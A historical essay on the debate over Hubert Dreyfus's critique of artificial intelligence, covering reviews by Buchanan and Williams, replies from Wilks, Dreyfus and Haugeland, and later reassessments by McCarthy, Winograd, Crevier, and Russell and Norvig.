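Bruce Buchanan reviewed Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* in late 1972. Buchanan had a doctorate in philosophy and worked with Feigenbaum at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that inferred molecular structure from chemical data. He wrote that the book's philosophy was interesting but that its attack on AI was not well reasoned. He complained that Dreyfus ignored roughly the latest third of the field's history. For example, the book dwelt on early translation programs, which relied mainly on grammar, and left out newer work that also used meaning and context. Dreyfus responded in the 1979 edition with a long new introduction about research from 1967 to 1977.

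Bernard Williams, a Cambridge philosopher, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He agreed that early researchers had been overconfident, but thought that the old failures mattered less and less. His main objection was that Dreyfus failed to distinguish two kinds of human ability. One is telling the essential from the inessential, which is part of solving any complex problem. Saying that machines cannot do this only repeats that they cannot solve such problems, without explaining why. The other is an experience, such as the feeling that a problem has suddenly organised itself around a promising approach. Williams accepted that perhaps no machine could have that experience, but argued that Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need it.

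This objection applies equally to the 1965 paper, and it explains why so many of Dreyfus's examples seem convincing as descriptions of people but prove little about computers. For example, the player experiences a sense that his opponent "looks weak over here", but a machine might be able to find the weak point without that experience.

Williams then took up the book's general arguments. Dreyfus had traced AI to a "Platonic" belief that being rational means breaking experience into separate elements and handling them by explicit rules. Williams answered that a theory can have this form even if the thing it describes does not, just as equations describe how the planets move without the planets solving them. Dreyfus had made nearly the same point in 1965 with the ion solution, but Williams used it to show that evidence about how people think does not rule out an explicit theory of what they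 do.

Dreyfus had also argued, following Wittgenstein, that understanding language requires a whole human form of life. Williams thought this overdone and asked why researchers could not simulate a simpler animal, or an ability that can be separated from the rest. Dreyfus also held that every rule needs another rule for applying it, until the series ends in facts about how people simply go on in certain ways. Williams accepted that there are such facts but saw no reason to think them inexplicable. If someone could explain them, he did not see why a programmer could not build that knowledge, or a weaker version, into a machine.

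Williams's last argument addressed Dreyfus's concession that people might one day build an artificial organism out of analogue parts. Williams replied that if they built it to behave in certain ways, rather than just growing it, they would have to understand how its structure produced its behaviour. He could not see why they would then be unable to model that structure on a digital computer.

Some of Williams's criticisms closely resemble Papert's. His calculation about searching checkers assumes five possible moves at each turn, as Papert's did. He also accused Dreyfus of demanding that machines be "unfailingly at least as intelligent as human beings sometimes are", which Papert had called the superhuman human fallacy. Williams had probably seen Papert's draft, or at least heard his arguments.

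### Replies to Williams

Eight days after the date on that issue, Yorick Wilks wrote to the editors from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973). He welcomed the review because AI researchers "seem unable or unwilling to defend themselves" against Dreyfus. Papert had written a very long defence almost six years earlier but had not published it, and Buchanan's review was short. A reader who followed the dispute only in print could reasonably have thought the field had no answer.

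Wilks also corrected Williams on a point in Dreyfus's favour. Williams had relied on the result that a digital computer can simulate any analogue process. Wilks replied that such a proof covers only the systems it defines, and that a system ordinarily called analogue might fall outside it. His example was three bodies attracting one another by gravity, because he thought it an open question whether digital methods could approximate their motion in general. He admitted that it was hard to see how three such bodies could imitate human behaviour. This possible exception has little practical importance, because computers routinely calculate such motions accurately over limited periods.

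Wilks also objected to the phrase "the way we do". Williams had written that cognitive simulation draws on how people actually solve problems. Wilks said it draws on how people *say* they solve problems, because nobody knew how the brain does it. He compared the task to working out which programming language a computer was using from only the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold its working data. That would be nearly impossible even though we know all the candidate languages, and we do not know any for the brain. His letter did not appear in the exchange the magazine printed the following June.

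Dreyfus's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books. He said he had been explaining a pattern, not offering a proof of impossibility. Programs succeeded when only a few clearly specified facts could matter, and failed when there was no such limit. In checkers, only the colour and position of the pieces count, not their size or temperature. In language, anything people know might matter, and how it matters can depend on the situation. For example, nobody would normally look for a book inside a fountain pen, but someone watching a James Bond film might.

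He illustrated the pattern with two recent programs from MIT. Terry Winograd's program could discuss a display of coloured blocks in English and move them on request, and it worked impressively. Eugene Charniak had tried to write one that understood a single episode of a children's story, but he had not yet succeeded, because even a simple story involves owning, giving and wanting. This claim was much more exact than the one Dreyfus had made in 1965, since it identified in advance the kind of task on which the programs of the time would fail.

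Dreyfus was less careful with Williams, whom he called gullible about progress in computing. As evidence that researchers had not become more modest, he quoted Simon, who had told the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1973 that the computer was "now showing intuition". He also cited Lighthill's gloomy report on the field. Williams answered that he had expressed no particular optimism about AI. He apologised for not making clear that Dreyfus had denied offering a proof, but said he still could not tell how much Dreyfus was claiming. He repeated that many of the book's arguments were of the wrong type to show anything relevant.

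The philosopher John Haugeland defended Dreyfus in the same issue. Williams had assumed that understanding an organism means knowing its parts and how they interact. Haugeland asked whether the brain has separate working parts, since its processes might blend into one another. In that case, a science of the mind might need a conceptual revolution as large as Galileo's in physics. Williams would not rule this out, but he asked whether we could then make an intelligent organism, and found no answer in either Dreyfus or Haugeland.

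### Why the response was so hostile

Dreyfus's tone contributed to this response. He compared researchers to alchemists, wrote that their optimism bordered on self-delusion, and likened their output to a mythical beast that secretes the fog it needs to breathe. Simon's remark about biting back shows that this hurt. Crevier later judged that researchers might have acted much earlier on some of Dreyfus's criticisms if he had made them less aggressively. But Oettinger had also been scathing about "over-zealous propagandists" in translation, and he remained respected enough to lead the main professional society in computing. Unlike Dreyfus, who had never worked on AI, Oettinger had built a translation program himself.

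Papert blamed the technical errors in Dreyfus's critique. The errors were real, and anyone who had programmed a game would have found the claim about checkers maddening. But researchers can usually ignore a critic who gets things wrong, and Papert said he replied because other people were praising Dreyfus.

Concern about money and prestige could plausibly explain the researchers' response, but there is little direct evidence for it. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere depended on government grants, and most American machine translation projects disappeared soon after ALPAC's report. In Britain, Lighthill's report led to deep cuts in AI research. But nobody has shown that Dreyfus's paper led anyone to lose a grant, and Papert mentions budgets in his memo only as a practical limit on research. The evidence that researchers cared about prestige is better, since Simon objected specifically to the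 RAND name on Dreyfus's paper.

The two camps did not divide neatly by profession, although many accounts describe a clash between two disciplines. Williams, a philosopher, rejected most of Dreyfus's arguments, while Oettinger, a computer scientist, admired them. McCorduck treats the affair as a study in commitment, in which both Dreyfus and the scientists opposing him found what they expected. This fits the way each side handled evidence. Dreyfus took a bad chess game as a sign of a permanent limit, while Papert took it as a sign of bugs.

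The accusation of dishonesty probably did more than any of these to make the dispute personal. Dreyfus could have argued that digital computers have limits without saying that Simon had misled the public. Instead, he attacked the reputation of one of the field's founders with a charge that was largely wrong. This helps explain why Papert called it "outrageous" to accuse Simon of even indirect cheating and planned a whole chapter on the subject.

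### Later reassessments

Some researchers later became more generous. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called the history of AI given by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus "approximately correct as far as it goes". He objected that they had left out his own programme, proposed in 1958, to give computers common sense. He wrote that it had looked difficult even then, so he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. His point was fair, since not everyone in the field shared Simon's predictions.

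Winograd's views changed more sharply. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which draws on Heidegger and argues that programs like Winograd's do not understand language. Crevier, who had worked in AI himself, wrote in 1993 that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved accurate and perceptive. In 1996 *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's leading journal, published several reviews of the latest edition of Dreyfus's book. In one of them, Collins accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but criticised what Collins believed lay behind them.

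In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig accept that Dreyfus raised important problems, such as how a program can use background knowledge, but point out that researchers have since worked on these problems and built solutions into their systems. They see this as evidence of progress in AI, not of its impossibility. Dreyfus said in 2007 that he figured he had won and that the other side had given up. This was reasonable as a claim about the symbolic AI of the 1960s, but only five years later neural networks began to outperform older methods of recognising photographs.

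By 2026 people were quoting the dispute often enough that Stager and Martinez asked in a title why a sixty-year-old argument was suddenly everywhere. Papert's draft is now freely available online, so readers can compare it with the paper it attacks, which few people could do in 1968.
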